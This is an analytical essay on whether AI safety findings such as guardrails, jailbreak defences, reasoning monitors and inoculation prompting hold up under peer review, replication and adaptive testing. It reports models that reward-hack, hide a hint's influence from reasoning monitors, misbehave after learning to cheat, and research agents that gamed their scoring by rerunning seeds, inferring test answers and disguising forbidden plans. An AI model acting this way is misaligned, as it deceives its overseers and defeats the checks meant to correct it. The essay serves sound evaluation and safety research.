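Following the rule does not guarantee honest reasoning. Redwood pointed out that training on a model's final answers can also change its reasoning, and that new models trained on older models' outputs may acquire bad behaviors from them. It thought either effect could easily matter more than OpenAI's small accident.

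### Research that companies do not publish

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to report their accidents, and outsiders would probably not have found out otherwise. Nobody outside the companies knows how much other safety research stays internal. The 2025 forum essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects what current and former employees have said about this. It expresses confidence that the leading companies keep some of this work to themselves, but much less confidence about why.

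Companies may often leave safety work unpublished for lack of time. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and a series of small engineering improvements may not seem worth a paper, even if together they make a product much safer. Companies also have good reasons to withhold some results. Details of a successful jailbreak could help attackers, and some safety methods would also help a competitor build a more capable model.

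Other reasons serve the company more than the public. A firm may want to be known as the only safe one, or to have a head start if laws become stricter. It may prefer not to publish a problem it hasn't solved, or a safeguard it considers too expensive to use, because people would ask why it doesn't use the safeguard. Self-driving car companies already behave similarly. In interviews for a 2025 study, people in that industry described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and a reason not to share crash data.

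Even within OpenAI, employees' accounts differ on how much safety work is published. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in 2025 that most of it was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of the company's research on the risk of human extinction was published. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance when he tried to publish on that subject. These statements can all be true, because French-Owen was mainly describing practical work on problems such as abuse and prompt injection, which is also the work most likely to end up in a product.

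Two Anthropic researchers told the essay's author that staff were largely free to publish but had to weigh the benefit against the effort. Google DeepMind has formal restrictions, including a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considers strategic, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report that the essay cites.

A six-month embargo on papers could often reverse the order in which research and products come out. Three of the four positive lags measured earlier were shorter than six months, namely those for spotlighting as advice, the instruction hierarchy and Constitutional Classifiers. If the companies had delayed those papers by six months and released the products on the same dates, all three safeguards would have reached users before the papers were published.

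When a company keeps a finding private, outsiders can't check it. They may also spend months on a problem that a company has already solved, or avoid one because they wrongly assume that a company is working on it. Other developers may release a model without a safeguard that a competitor knows to be effective. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, tries to reduce these problems. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the forum to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The forum's public material doesn't show that the agreement covers safeguards, and independent researchers don't get the information that the four companies share.

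### Adoption as a form of replication

One could argue that outsiders need fewer papers if companies keep adopting the findings. To build a finding into a product, engineers usually have to make it work with a new model and on data the original researchers never saw, which is close to replicating it. Companies also have a reason to be careful, since a bad filter annoys customers and a weak one can lead to an embarrassing failure.

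Outsiders see only a company's decision about whether to adopt a finding. Suppose companies adopt 40% of the findings that work and 20% of those that don't. Someone who gave a finding a 50% chance of working should raise that to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%, on learning that a company had adopted it. That is useful evidence, but weaker than a good published test. The real percentages are unknown, and they may be close together for cheap safeguards, because a company loses little by adding one that does nothing.

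Adoption also doesn't show how well a safeguard works. A company can sensibly add a filter that stops one attack in five, while its customers assume that it achieves the much higher rate reported in the preprint. Engineers rarely announce that they tried a finding and gave up on it.

Companies sometimes publish their results from testing someone else's method. Google's researchers tested Microsoft's spotlighting and Anthropic's moving-average probe on Gemini, and reported that spotlighting performed poorly and that the probe raised far too many false alarms. They published figures and described their method, so readers can judge the results even though a company may have an interest in finding fault with a competitor's work.

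## Peer review and replication of safety findings

Outsiders learned how Microsoft's and Anthropic's methods performed on Gemini only because Google published its tests. Outside the companies, researchers check safety findings mainly through peer review and replication. Replication takes much longer than review, and far fewer safety papers are replicated.

### Review at conferences and on forums

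Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where review is hurried. Organisers receive all the papers at once, often recruit reviewers from among the authors, and announce every decision on the same day. In October 2026 the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of a reinforcement learning conference, dropped this system and began accepting papers all year. Its editors explained that when they assigned all the reviewers at once, they had to choose them by availability, not necessarily by expertise. A single decision date also left too little time for some papers, for example when a reviewer failed to send a report.

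A poor match between paper and reviewer can matter a great deal for a safeguard. An expert on text classifiers can tell whether a new filter beats older ones, but may not ask whether anyone tried to bypass it. Conferences can reduce this problem by grouping safety papers. AAAI (2026), which runs one of the large AI conferences, has a special track for AI alignment in its proceedings.

On forums, a finding can get expert criticism within hours. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the founding document of a replication group, gives two reasons why this often fails to correct a paper. Somebody other than the authors has to study the work closely enough to find the fault, and the authors then have to accept the criticism and revise the paper. Even well-meaning authors may not manage the second step, because someone with 50 papers can't spend years answering every objection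 to each of them.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is a new attempt to combine the speed of a forum with the care of a good academic journal. Its founders think that machine-learning conferences have a "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated" pool of reviewers, that workshops filter papers poorly, and that forums give deep expert review only to the most popular work. The founders have a reason to be critical because they are promoting an alternative, but the Reinforcement Learning Journal's editors had similar complaints about their own system.

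The main experiment is paying reviewers, probably about $500 to $2,000 per paper. In one proposed scheme, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, and twice that for an excellent report. The reviewer also earns $100 for each week the report arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent one that arrived two weeks early would earn $1,200, and $300 more if the reviewer also wrote a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

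The founders tried a smaller version at their ODYSSEY conference in 2025, offering up to $500 per reviewer at a cost of about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but later replies to authors were slow, perhaps because the payment didn't depend on them. The conference deadline may also explain the promptness, so the trial is weak evidence that money speeds up review. Payment also won't work for everyone, since most staff at the British AI Security Institute, which has tested many safeguards, would not be allowed to take the money, though they could have it donated to charity.

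The public summaries may be more useful than the payments. Readers learn very little from a conference's decision to accept a paper about which claims the reviewers doubted. The journal plans to print a reviewer's account of the caveats beside the authors' abstract, and its policy is that this account should warn readers when the authors haven't shared their code or data. If the authors and reviewers cannot agree on the wording, the authors may withdraw the paper. The preprint then stays online without the criticism, unless a reviewer posts that criticism separately.

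The journal will do little to check most of the safeguards described so far, because it wants papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model or dataset were removed. It declines without review benchmark papers, training techniques judged mainly by performance, and "attack and defense results that do not engage with theory". A paper like *Llama Guard*, which presents a classifier and its scores, would probably not reach a reviewer. The journal does welcome refutations of published results and rigorous studies of misbehaviour in leading models, so it could publish some failed replications, but it would be less likely to publish a plain confirmation that a filter works as described.

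MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on October 22 that anyone could submit papers to it. At about that time, the journal's home page listed four papers under review, all mainly theoretical or surveys of earlier work, with three of the nine reviewer places across them filled. Nobody can tell yet whether paid reviewers catch more mistakes than unpaid ones.

### How often AI results can be repeated

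Peer reviewers rarely find out whether rerunning a paper's experiments would give the same results. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results of 30 highly cited AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not get, and spent up to 40 working hours on each of the other 22 without asking the original authors for help.

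| What the authors had shared | Papers tried | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team therefore had at least partial success with 86% of the papers that came with code and data, and with 33% of those that came with data only. These rates are for different tasks, because the team could mostly rerun the original analysis when it had the code, but otherwise had to write its own version from the description, which is closer to replication. The overall rate was 50% (11 of 22), but that figure would change if a different share of the papers came with code, even if no paper became easier to repeat.

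The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be pure luck. If sharing code made no difference, at least six of the seven papers with code would be among the 11 successes only about 3% of the time. But authors who share their code may also be more careful, so requiring everyone to share code might not raise the success rate to 86%.

The team counted a paper as "reproduced" if every experiment it completed agreed with the original, even if it did not complete them all. It completed every experiment for only three of the 22 papers, so at least three of the six reproduced papers were only partly checked. But the team also ran out of time on 12 papers, some of which might have been reproduced with another week's work.

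In an earlier study that Gundersen and colleagues discuss, Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. He worked over several years, chose papers close to his own expertise and counted a paper as reproduced if 75% of its claims held. Gundersen and colleagues report that his success rate rose to 84% after he contacted the authors. His rate was higher than theirs, but that doesn't mean his papers were more reliable, because almost all of the two studies' rules differed.

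In the Gundersen study, papers that described their data poorly were particularly hard to reproduce. The team failed to reproduce any of the five papers whose named dataset didn't match the version available online, or any of the four that didn't explain how they divided the data between training and testing. Untidy or incomplete code mattered much less, provided some of it had been released in readable form. Guardrail makers who release a model but keep its test data private, as Meta did with LlamaFirewall's reasoning monitor, may therefore be withholding the part that matters more for replication.

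None of the 22 papers involved a modern language model, and the conferences have since introduced checklists that encourage authors to share code and data. Reproduction may be easier now for work on open models, but Gundersen and colleagues think independent reproduction may be almost impossible for experiments on models whose code and training data are secret.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

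Much of the work in replication is programming, which AI agents can now do quickly. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks. One model planned each program from the paper, a second wrote it and a third checked it line by line against the plan. Each attack took 28 minutes on average to rebuild. The agents could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks and had only the paper's text for the other eight.

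The team then tested each attack under conditions as close as possible to the original ones, including the same target model. For each attack it calculated a gap,

Δ = (new attack success rate) − (published attack success rate)

in percentage points. The mean gap was +0.26, and individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20. The mean makes the match look closer than it was, because positive and negative gaps cancel. Ignoring the signs, the average gap was 5.7 points, which is a better guide to how far any one published rate might be off.

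The mean also has an upward bias. Whenever a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, the team had a more capable agent look for the problem, repair the program and test it again. It kept the new version only if its success rate was no lower than before. If Δ′ is the gap after the repair, the final gap for such an attack is

max(Δ, Δ′)

which can be higher than Δ but never lower. Attacks that did more than 10 points *better* than published got no such second look.

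Suppose three rebuilt attacks have gaps of −14, 0 and +14, with a mean of zero. The repair pass applies only to the first. If the repaired version has a gap of −5 when tested, the mean rises to +3. If its gap is −20, the team keeps the old version and the mean stays at zero. Even a repair that changed nothing would raise the mean on average, because success rates vary from run to run and the team would keep the higher of the two results.

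In the real study, the 30 gaps add up to only about 8 points (30 × 0.26), so a single repair that raised one attack by 8 points would account for the whole positive mean. Repairing large shortfalls made sense, since they often mean that the agents misunderstood the paper. But a large excess can also be a mistake, or a sign that the new program is no longer quite the same attack. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest excesses partly to a more reliable implementation. Investigating large gaps in both directions, or publishing the mean from before the repairs, would have avoided the bias.

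The 5.7-point average is still fairly reassuring about the published strength of these attacks. It doesn't show whether published defences work as well as reported, which matters more to a company choosing a safeguard.

The match also applies to the original target models, and the same attacks may do much better or worse on others. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 known kinds of attack to 264 harmful requests and eight open-weight models. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. The average increase was about 21 points for the three smallest models, which implies that it was close to zero for the other five. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked.

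The three models may have been unusually robust, may have failed to decode the disguised requests, or may have refused because they detected the style of a jailbreak. Some of the difference may also come from the scoring, since the language models that judged the answers tended to label safe ones as unsafe. These results are not a replication rate, because the benchmark did not recreate each paper's original test. MLCommons also keeps the attack prompts private, which limits misuse but allows only approved auditors and researchers to reproduce the results.

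### Second Look Research

Second Look Research was set up to replicate AI safety papers. It grew out of a complaint on LessWrong that results from several well-received papers were hard to replicate. The complaint did not name the papers, so readers could not check it. According to the founder's comments under the *Principles*, senior researchers had expressed the same worry, mostly in private.

The group first writes its own version of an experiment, following the paper's description exactly. If it gets the same result, it looks for weaknesses that a simple rerun would miss. For example, the effect may appear in only one family of models, or the authors may have compared their method with a badly built alternative. If the group can't reproduce the result, it asks the authors for help and publishes their comments if the two sides still disagree.

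The founder warned against setting out to find bad papers, because a team with that aim will always find something to criticise. He expected most replications to find no more than two very minor issues. He also accepted that a failed replication is as open to doubt as the original paper, since the replicators may have made the mistake.

One of the group's replications concerns the monitoring of written reasoning, which OpenAI already relies on. Emmons and colleagues had found that Gemini models hid the influence of a hint mainly when the task was easy. When using the hint required real computation, the models did that computation in writing, where a monitor could see it. This finding supports monitoring if dangerous tasks are also difficult.

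Arav Dhoot, a fellow at Second Look, repeated the test in 2026 on 11 models from six families. Each model answered difficult multiple-choice questions, some with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. A simple hint gave the answer directly, while a complex one required arithmetic. Dhoot measured how often a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose that answer without a hint.

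With simple hints, this difference was positive for every model, ranging from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was never more than about 5 points. The original finding therefore also held for models other than Gemini, including much more capable ones.

In one important change to the method, Dhoot used only questions that a model could usually answer correctly without a hint, so that a wrong answer was more likely to come from the hint than from the difficulty of the question. With this change, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints about half as often. Without it, his figures were close to the original ones, so an error in his own program is unlikely to explain the difference.

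Models might ignore a complex hint because they can't decode it, or because they can decode it but are less likely to follow it when they have to reason openly. This test can't distinguish between the two explanations. In a further experiment, nearly every model could decode the hints when allowed to write out its reasoning, so inability is a less likely explanation.

That experiment used five kinds of hint at three levels of difficulty. Some models could solve hints without written reasoning that others had to work through in writing. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for instance, could multiply long numbers this way, while most of the others could not. Models usually wrote their work down even when they didn't need to. No model's rate of concealment exceeded 30% for any kind of hint.

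This openness is encouraging, but Dhoot points out that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor. His tests also put no pressure on the models to hide anything. The results support using reasoning monitors on current models under ordinary conditions, but a company would need to repeat the tests for each new model.

Second Look's record does not give a success rate for safety research as a whole, because the group does not choose papers at random. It prefers papers that are influential, that other research depends on and that seem unlikely to replicate, and it also considers cost and how recent a paper is. These criteria are sensible for a small budget, but choosing doubtful papers should produce more failures than a random sample would, and leaving out expensive experiments could raise or lower the rate.

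### Inoculation prompting

A finding that a company uses in training can be hard to replicate, as inoculation prompting shows. The method addresses a side effect of reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score by exploiting a fault in its test. For example, a model learning to program might find a way to make the tests pass without solving the problem.

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in this way also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one bad behaviour leads to others. A possible explanation is that a model trained to do bad things also learns to treat itself as a bad model in general.

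Inoculation prompting is meant to keep a model that learns to cheat from misbehaving more widely. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but because cheating no longer breaks a rule, it is less likely to learn to break rules in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. Anthropic said it was already using the method to train Claude.

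Outsiders could not repeat the experiment on Claude because they had neither its weights nor its training environments. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the British AI Security Institute published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which describes their attempt to repeat it on four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. They trained the models on competitive programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. Some models learned about the loopholes from their instructions, and others from about 70,000 artificial documents.

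The first part of Anthropic's finding replicated well when the instructions described the loopholes. All four models learned to cheat in most settings, even though those instructions prohibited it. When the models had only the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither gpt-oss model did.

The spread to other bad behaviour was much less consistent. One Olmo model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of attempts on one test, but did something clearly misaligned in only 2.5% to 5.5% of attempts on three others. Two of the four models misbehaved more after reading the documents, before they had any chance to cheat. Anthropic had not seen this in its own experiment.

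Golechha and colleagues had also changed the tests. The original graders sometimes counted confused or evasive answers from small models as misaligned, so the team switched to a stricter grader and dropped two of the six tests. These changes were probably an improvement, but they make the two sets of figures hard to compare. The team suggested several other reasons for the weaker effect, including smaller models, loopholes that were easy to memorise and the lack of training to give the models a stable character. Anthropic's result may depend on something particular to Claude, or the open version may have left out something important.

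The test of inoculation prompting itself is much smaller and appears in an appendix. The team trained the smallest model, Olmo 7B, six times, varying the instructions. In two runs the team asked for or permitted cheating, in two it discouraged cheating, in one it gave a neutral instruction, and in one it added no instruction. The model learned to cheat in all six runs, and learned fastest when asked to.

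The effect on other behaviour is unclear, partly because the team's wording is ambiguous. The team reports that misbehaviour on two tests was highest "with inoculation prompts", but the same paragraph uses that term for all six versions, including those that discouraged cheating. If the term here means only the instructions that allowed cheating, the result is the opposite of Anthropic's. The team concluded only that its results were "not as clear" as the original ones.

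The experiment could not have settled the matter, because it had only one run for each instruction. Elsewhere in the study, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point scored 65% and 39% on the test about framing a colleague, so a difference that large between two instructions could easily be chance.

There was also little misbehaviour to prevent, which makes any preventive effect hard to detect. In the main experiment, the same model with the same training penalty had an average misalignment score of 4.3%. (That average matches the sum of the four remaining test scores divided by six. Dividing by four would give 6.4%.)

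The replication therefore gives no good independent evidence that inoculation prompting works or that it fails. A better test would use a model that clearly misbehaves without the method, and several runs for each instruction. Other researchers could do this fairly easily because the team released its models, environments, data and settings, along with a guide to repeating the training with public software.

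The attempt also had an unexpected result involving a penalty that developers often add during training to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour. When the penalty was higher, some models kept cheating while their written reasoning looked like honest work on the problem. The team compared only a few runs and did not claim that the higher penalty caused this. If the effect is real, an ordinary training setting could weaken the reasoning monitors that Dhoot's results support.

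### Would important findings be checked anyway?

Some readers of the *Principles* doubted that the field needs a special group for replication. One argued that a finding attracts critics once enough depends on it, citing a well-known graph by the evaluation group METR that many people have examined closely. Another wanted to see a recent case in which an early replication would have saved other researchers significant work.

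The founder replied that waiting until a finding is that important is bad practice, because by then other people have built on it. His one example of a misleading paper, an older Redwood Research study of adversarial training, was not very strong, since its authors had themselves published a correction. The case shows that a prominent safety paper can mislead readers, but also that authors sometimes correct their work without a replication team.

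He argued more convincingly that replication is also useful when a finding holds up, because researchers who don't know which results to trust may avoid building on good ones. One reader added that authors might describe their weak results more openly if they expected somebody to check.

The history of inoculation prompting partly supports the sceptics, since a government team began work on it without encouragement from Second Look. But the method was tested in only six training runs, reported in an appendix, which were too few to answer the question. Attention also tends to depend more on how famous a finding is than on how widely it is used. Meta's original Prompt Guard had been downloaded millions of times by September 2026, but a small filter inside a product is much less likely to start a public argument than a famous graph.

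Another reader suggested that companies already replicate important findings when they adopt them. But a company's engineers may spend weeks on a method before they discover a flaw that an outside check could have caught earlier.

### What a rate for deployed safeguards would need

None of these studies shows how often the findings behind deployed safeguards replicate. To measure that, researchers would need to sample at random from a list of safeguards in use. Companies would need to help compile the list because they don't disclose every method they use. Selecting papers because they look weak or come with convenient code would not give a representative rate.

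Before testing each safeguard, researchers should write down the exact claim and how close a new result must be to the original to count as a successful replication. The choice of margin can change the outcome. All 30 of the attacks rebuilt by Fang and colleagues would pass with a margin of 20 points, but at least three would fail with a margin of 10.

They would also need a rule for attempts that end without a result. In the Gundersen study, the team succeeded at least partly with 5 of the 15 papers that shared only data, or 33%. Leaving out the five that gave no result would raise this to 50%. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know which one a study reports. For the same reason, reruns of the original code and new implementations should have separate rates.

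A precise estimate would require a much larger sample than most existing studies have. With 22 safeguards and a true rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take nearly 100 safeguards, and comparing filters with training methods would take more.

Access would probably be the hardest part. An outside team can test an open guardrail for the cost of computing and staff time. Testing a method such as inoculation prompting would require training a model with and without it, several times each, in the company's own training environments. A company could do this on a smaller internal model under the confidential supervision of a government institute or independent evaluator, as long as the supervising body was free to publish failures as well as successes.

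Each replication should also include an adaptive test, even if the original paper had none.

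## Why tests at publication can overstate protection

A safeguard can pass an honest, reproducible test and still protect users much less than its score suggests. The test may use weaker attacks than real attackers do, or count the wrong answers as successes. The failures that matter may be too rare to appear in the test, and the product may differ from the system in the paper.

### Fixed sets of attacks

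A static test measures a safeguard's average performance against the attacks someone happened to collect. Real attackers keep trying until something works, then use it again, so their success rate is closer to that of the best attack than to the mean. Suppose 99 attacks never work and one works 90% of the time. The attack success rate in the test is 0.9%, but anyone who finds the attack that works can succeed 90% of the time.

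Testing jailbreaks one at a time can overstate protection, because an attacker can try several on the same question and keep the best answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 known jailbreaks and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it would help an attacker. Against GPT-4o, the best single jailbreak averaged 0.74 and most scored below 0.2. Choosing the best jailbreak for each question raised the average to 0.95, though part of that rise is luck, since the highest of 37 imperfect scores tends to be too high.

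A collection can also contain many attacks that would never have worked. In the Constitutional Classifiers preprint, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of their red-teamers' prompts, and even a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them. The classifiers cut this to 0.5%, a large improvement, but they did not stop 99.5% of working attacks, because most of the prompts failed even without them. An improved version did better still, but the team warned that this result might not be representative because the red-teamers had not aimed their attacks at that version.

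In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

Static tests are still useful for comparing versions, because a company can easily rerun one after every change. Adaptive tests are harder to do well. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers who attacked image classifiers could limit the changes an attacker might make and let software search for the worst one. An attacker can send a language model any text, and when the paper was written, people still found stronger attacks than software did. A low attack success rate in an adaptive test may therefore mean only that the testers weren't very good.

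### What counts as a successful attack

Testers also need a rule for deciding when an attack has worked. In many early papers, researchers counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success. Souly's team tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and found the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

To measure the problem, the team hired five people to rate 1,361 answers that four models had given to jailbreak prompts. It then compared these ratings with the scores from several automatic methods, including its own, StrongREJECT. In StrongREJECT, a language model decides whether an answer refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is. The score is

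(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

where *refused* is 0 or 1 and the two ratings run from 0 to 1. A willing answer with no usable information scores zero, the same as a refusal.

In the table, a positive error means the method overstated the jailbreaks' success. The last column compares each method's ranking of the jailbreaks with the human ranking for one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

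| Scoring method | Average error on the 0–1 scale | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Scoring jailbreaks by searching responses for refusal phrases overstated their success by almost half the scale, and the resulting ranking was closer to reversed than to correct. Souly and colleagues found that one reason was that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals also tended to make the answers worse. This happened even when the team used them on a model without safety training or added them to ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o.

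Overstating how often attacks succeed can also exaggerate how much danger a safeguard removes. Suppose an unprotected chatbot answers 600 of 1,000 attacks, and 100 of the answers are useful to the attacker. A filter stops all 500 useless answers, which contain many alarming words, and 20 of the useful ones. The filter cuts the attack success rate from 60% to 8% if every answer counts as a success, but only from 10% to 8% if useful answers alone are counted.

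Scoring has improved since then. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scoring methods that recur in recent research with human labels on two sets of answers. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of answers in one set and 95.2% in the other. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench also did well. The developers of JADES built one of the sets, but JADES also came first on the other.

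High agreement with human labels can hide many mistakes. In the second set, people had labelled only 73 of 330 answers as successful jailbreaks, so a method that called everything a failure would have been right 78% of the time. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the successes it counted were real. Mu's figures imply that it counted 85 successes, of which 30 were wrong, and missed 18 real ones. These errors partly cancel, so the overall success rate comes out at 26% instead of 22%, but a researcher who used the same judge to identify which attacks worked would be much further off.

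In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four automatic judges, including HarmBench and Llama Guard 3, were on average only slightly better than chance. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels on answers from open models under attack. But they labelled only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already scored as harmful, so the judges were tested on unusually hard cases and the result does not estimate their accuracy on all answers.

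The human labels are more worrying for StrongREJECT itself. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (22%) as harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong counts.) One likely reason is that some attacks produce up to 10,000 answers to a single request. A judge that wrongly counts one in a thousand harmless answers as harmful would find about ten successes among 10,000 harmless answers, so an attack that produces enough answers can appear to succeed through the judge's mistakes alone.

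A judge can also miss real harm, which makes a safeguard look better than it is. Rando and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a safeguard uses the same language model as the test's judge. The safeguard has already blocked everything the judge would flag, so its attack success rate is zero by definition. Using a different judge helps, but people still need to read some of the answers that the judge labeled safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers the judge missed.

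### Rare requests and rare failures

If harmful requests were rare enough, most of the requests that classifiers refused would be harmless, even if the classifiers were much more accurate than the invented poison filter. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and a company's classifiers refuse 0.05% of traffic, the share that Cunningham and colleagues measured for Anthropic's newest system. Out of 100,000 requests, one is harmful and the classifiers refuse 50, so at most 2% of the refusals are correct.

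More generally, if a share *b* of requests is harmful, the classifiers catch a share *r* of those, and they refuse a share *f* of all traffic, then the share of refusals that are correct is

*rb*/*f*

If the classifiers caught only half the harmful requests, 1% of refusals would be correct. For half the refusals to be correct, the classifiers could refuse at most 0.002% of traffic, even if they caught every harmful request.

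The figure of one in 100,000 is an assumption, but some measured rates are of a similar size. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports between 0.1 and 4.6 disallowed answers about extremism per 100,000 ChatGPT replies, depending on the model. Requests for such answers are presumably more common than the answers themselves.

The classifiers may be worth keeping even if most of their refusals are wrong. In the example, they wrongly refuse only 49 harmless requests in 100,000, which may be acceptable to stop one person who wants help with a weapon. But the company can't treat a refusal as good evidence that a user is dangerous. It also can't tell from the refusal rate whether the classifiers work, because a program that refused 50 requests at random would have the same rate. People might have to read hundreds of thousands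 of allowed requests to find out what the classifiers miss.

Rare failures cause a similar problem in red-teaming. Anthropic's testers spent over 1,700 hours on the newest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but the true rate is probably not zero. If testers find such jailbreaks independently at an average rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). This chance is 5% when *λT* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*T* (the rule of three). For 1,700 hours, the bound is about one universal jailbreak per 567 hours.

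The bound applies only to testers of the same skill working under the same conditions. The test result is compatible with equally skilled attackers finding an average of anywhere from zero to about 18 universal jailbreaks in 10,000 hours. A more skilled group could find more.

The calculation also wrongly treats all hours as equal. One tester needed 100 hours to find the only universal jailbreak that the bounty produced for an earlier version of the classifiers. A hundred people who each gave up after an hour might have found nothing. The count of zero also includes only universal jailbreaks. The testers found one other serious vulnerability in the newest system, and counting it as a failure raises the upper bound to 4.74/*T*, or about one per 358 hours.

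### From the experiment to the product

Researchers usually develop a method on small models and tidy data, and its success may depend on both. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026 with AI agents that devise alignment methods, which are ways of training a model to behave as its developers intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The researchers measured the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

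Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened performance on coding.

In April 2026 the team reported a production-scale test on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method. According to the full report, it was one of the top methods and had scored 0.78, while the best had scored 0.97. The best method may therefore still work at that scale. The team also suspected that its way of getting judgments out of the larger model was too simple. This was one trial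 of one idea, but it shows that a method can score well on small models and give no clear improvement on a production model.

The agents also gamed the scoring, which allowed unlimited submissions. Some trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points and kept the version that happened to score highest. Others worked out the correct answers to test questions from changes in their score. The researchers had not predicted this, and the agents found new ways to cheat after the team tried to stop them. Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should test such methods on data the agents have never had access to.

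In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that their agents had trained small models to avoid ten failures, including deception and complying with jailbreaks. For each failure, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the team had hidden from the agents. The methods the team selected also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is much better evidence of transfer than the April study gave, although the larger models had at most about 33 billion parameters.

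Anthropic announced that the agents had found these fixes "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its whole 95% confidence interval on a capability test lay below the original model's, so a drop of about 11 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall about one time in a thousand. The methods probably reduced capabilities somewhat, even though no single drop was large enough to fail the check.

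The team also tried a model much closer to a product. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the agent had used this audit to choose the best of more than 50 attempts, so the 65% is probably somewhat too high. The researchers did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model might well receive.

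A monitor found attempted cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts (2.4%) from the ten main experiments. In 26 of these, the agent retrained the same model hoping for a better score. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from a transcript with detected cheating. The monitor used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and may have missed some of the things the agents missed. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the agents still tended to write about it in their reasoning.

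### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

OpenAI has tried to make tests more like real use by basing them on past conversations. In the method Williams and colleagues presented in June 2026, a company takes a sample of recent conversations, removes personal details and cuts each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Another model searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counts the known kinds, and the company uses the counts to forecast how often each will occur after release. Once the model is released, the company grades real replies in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

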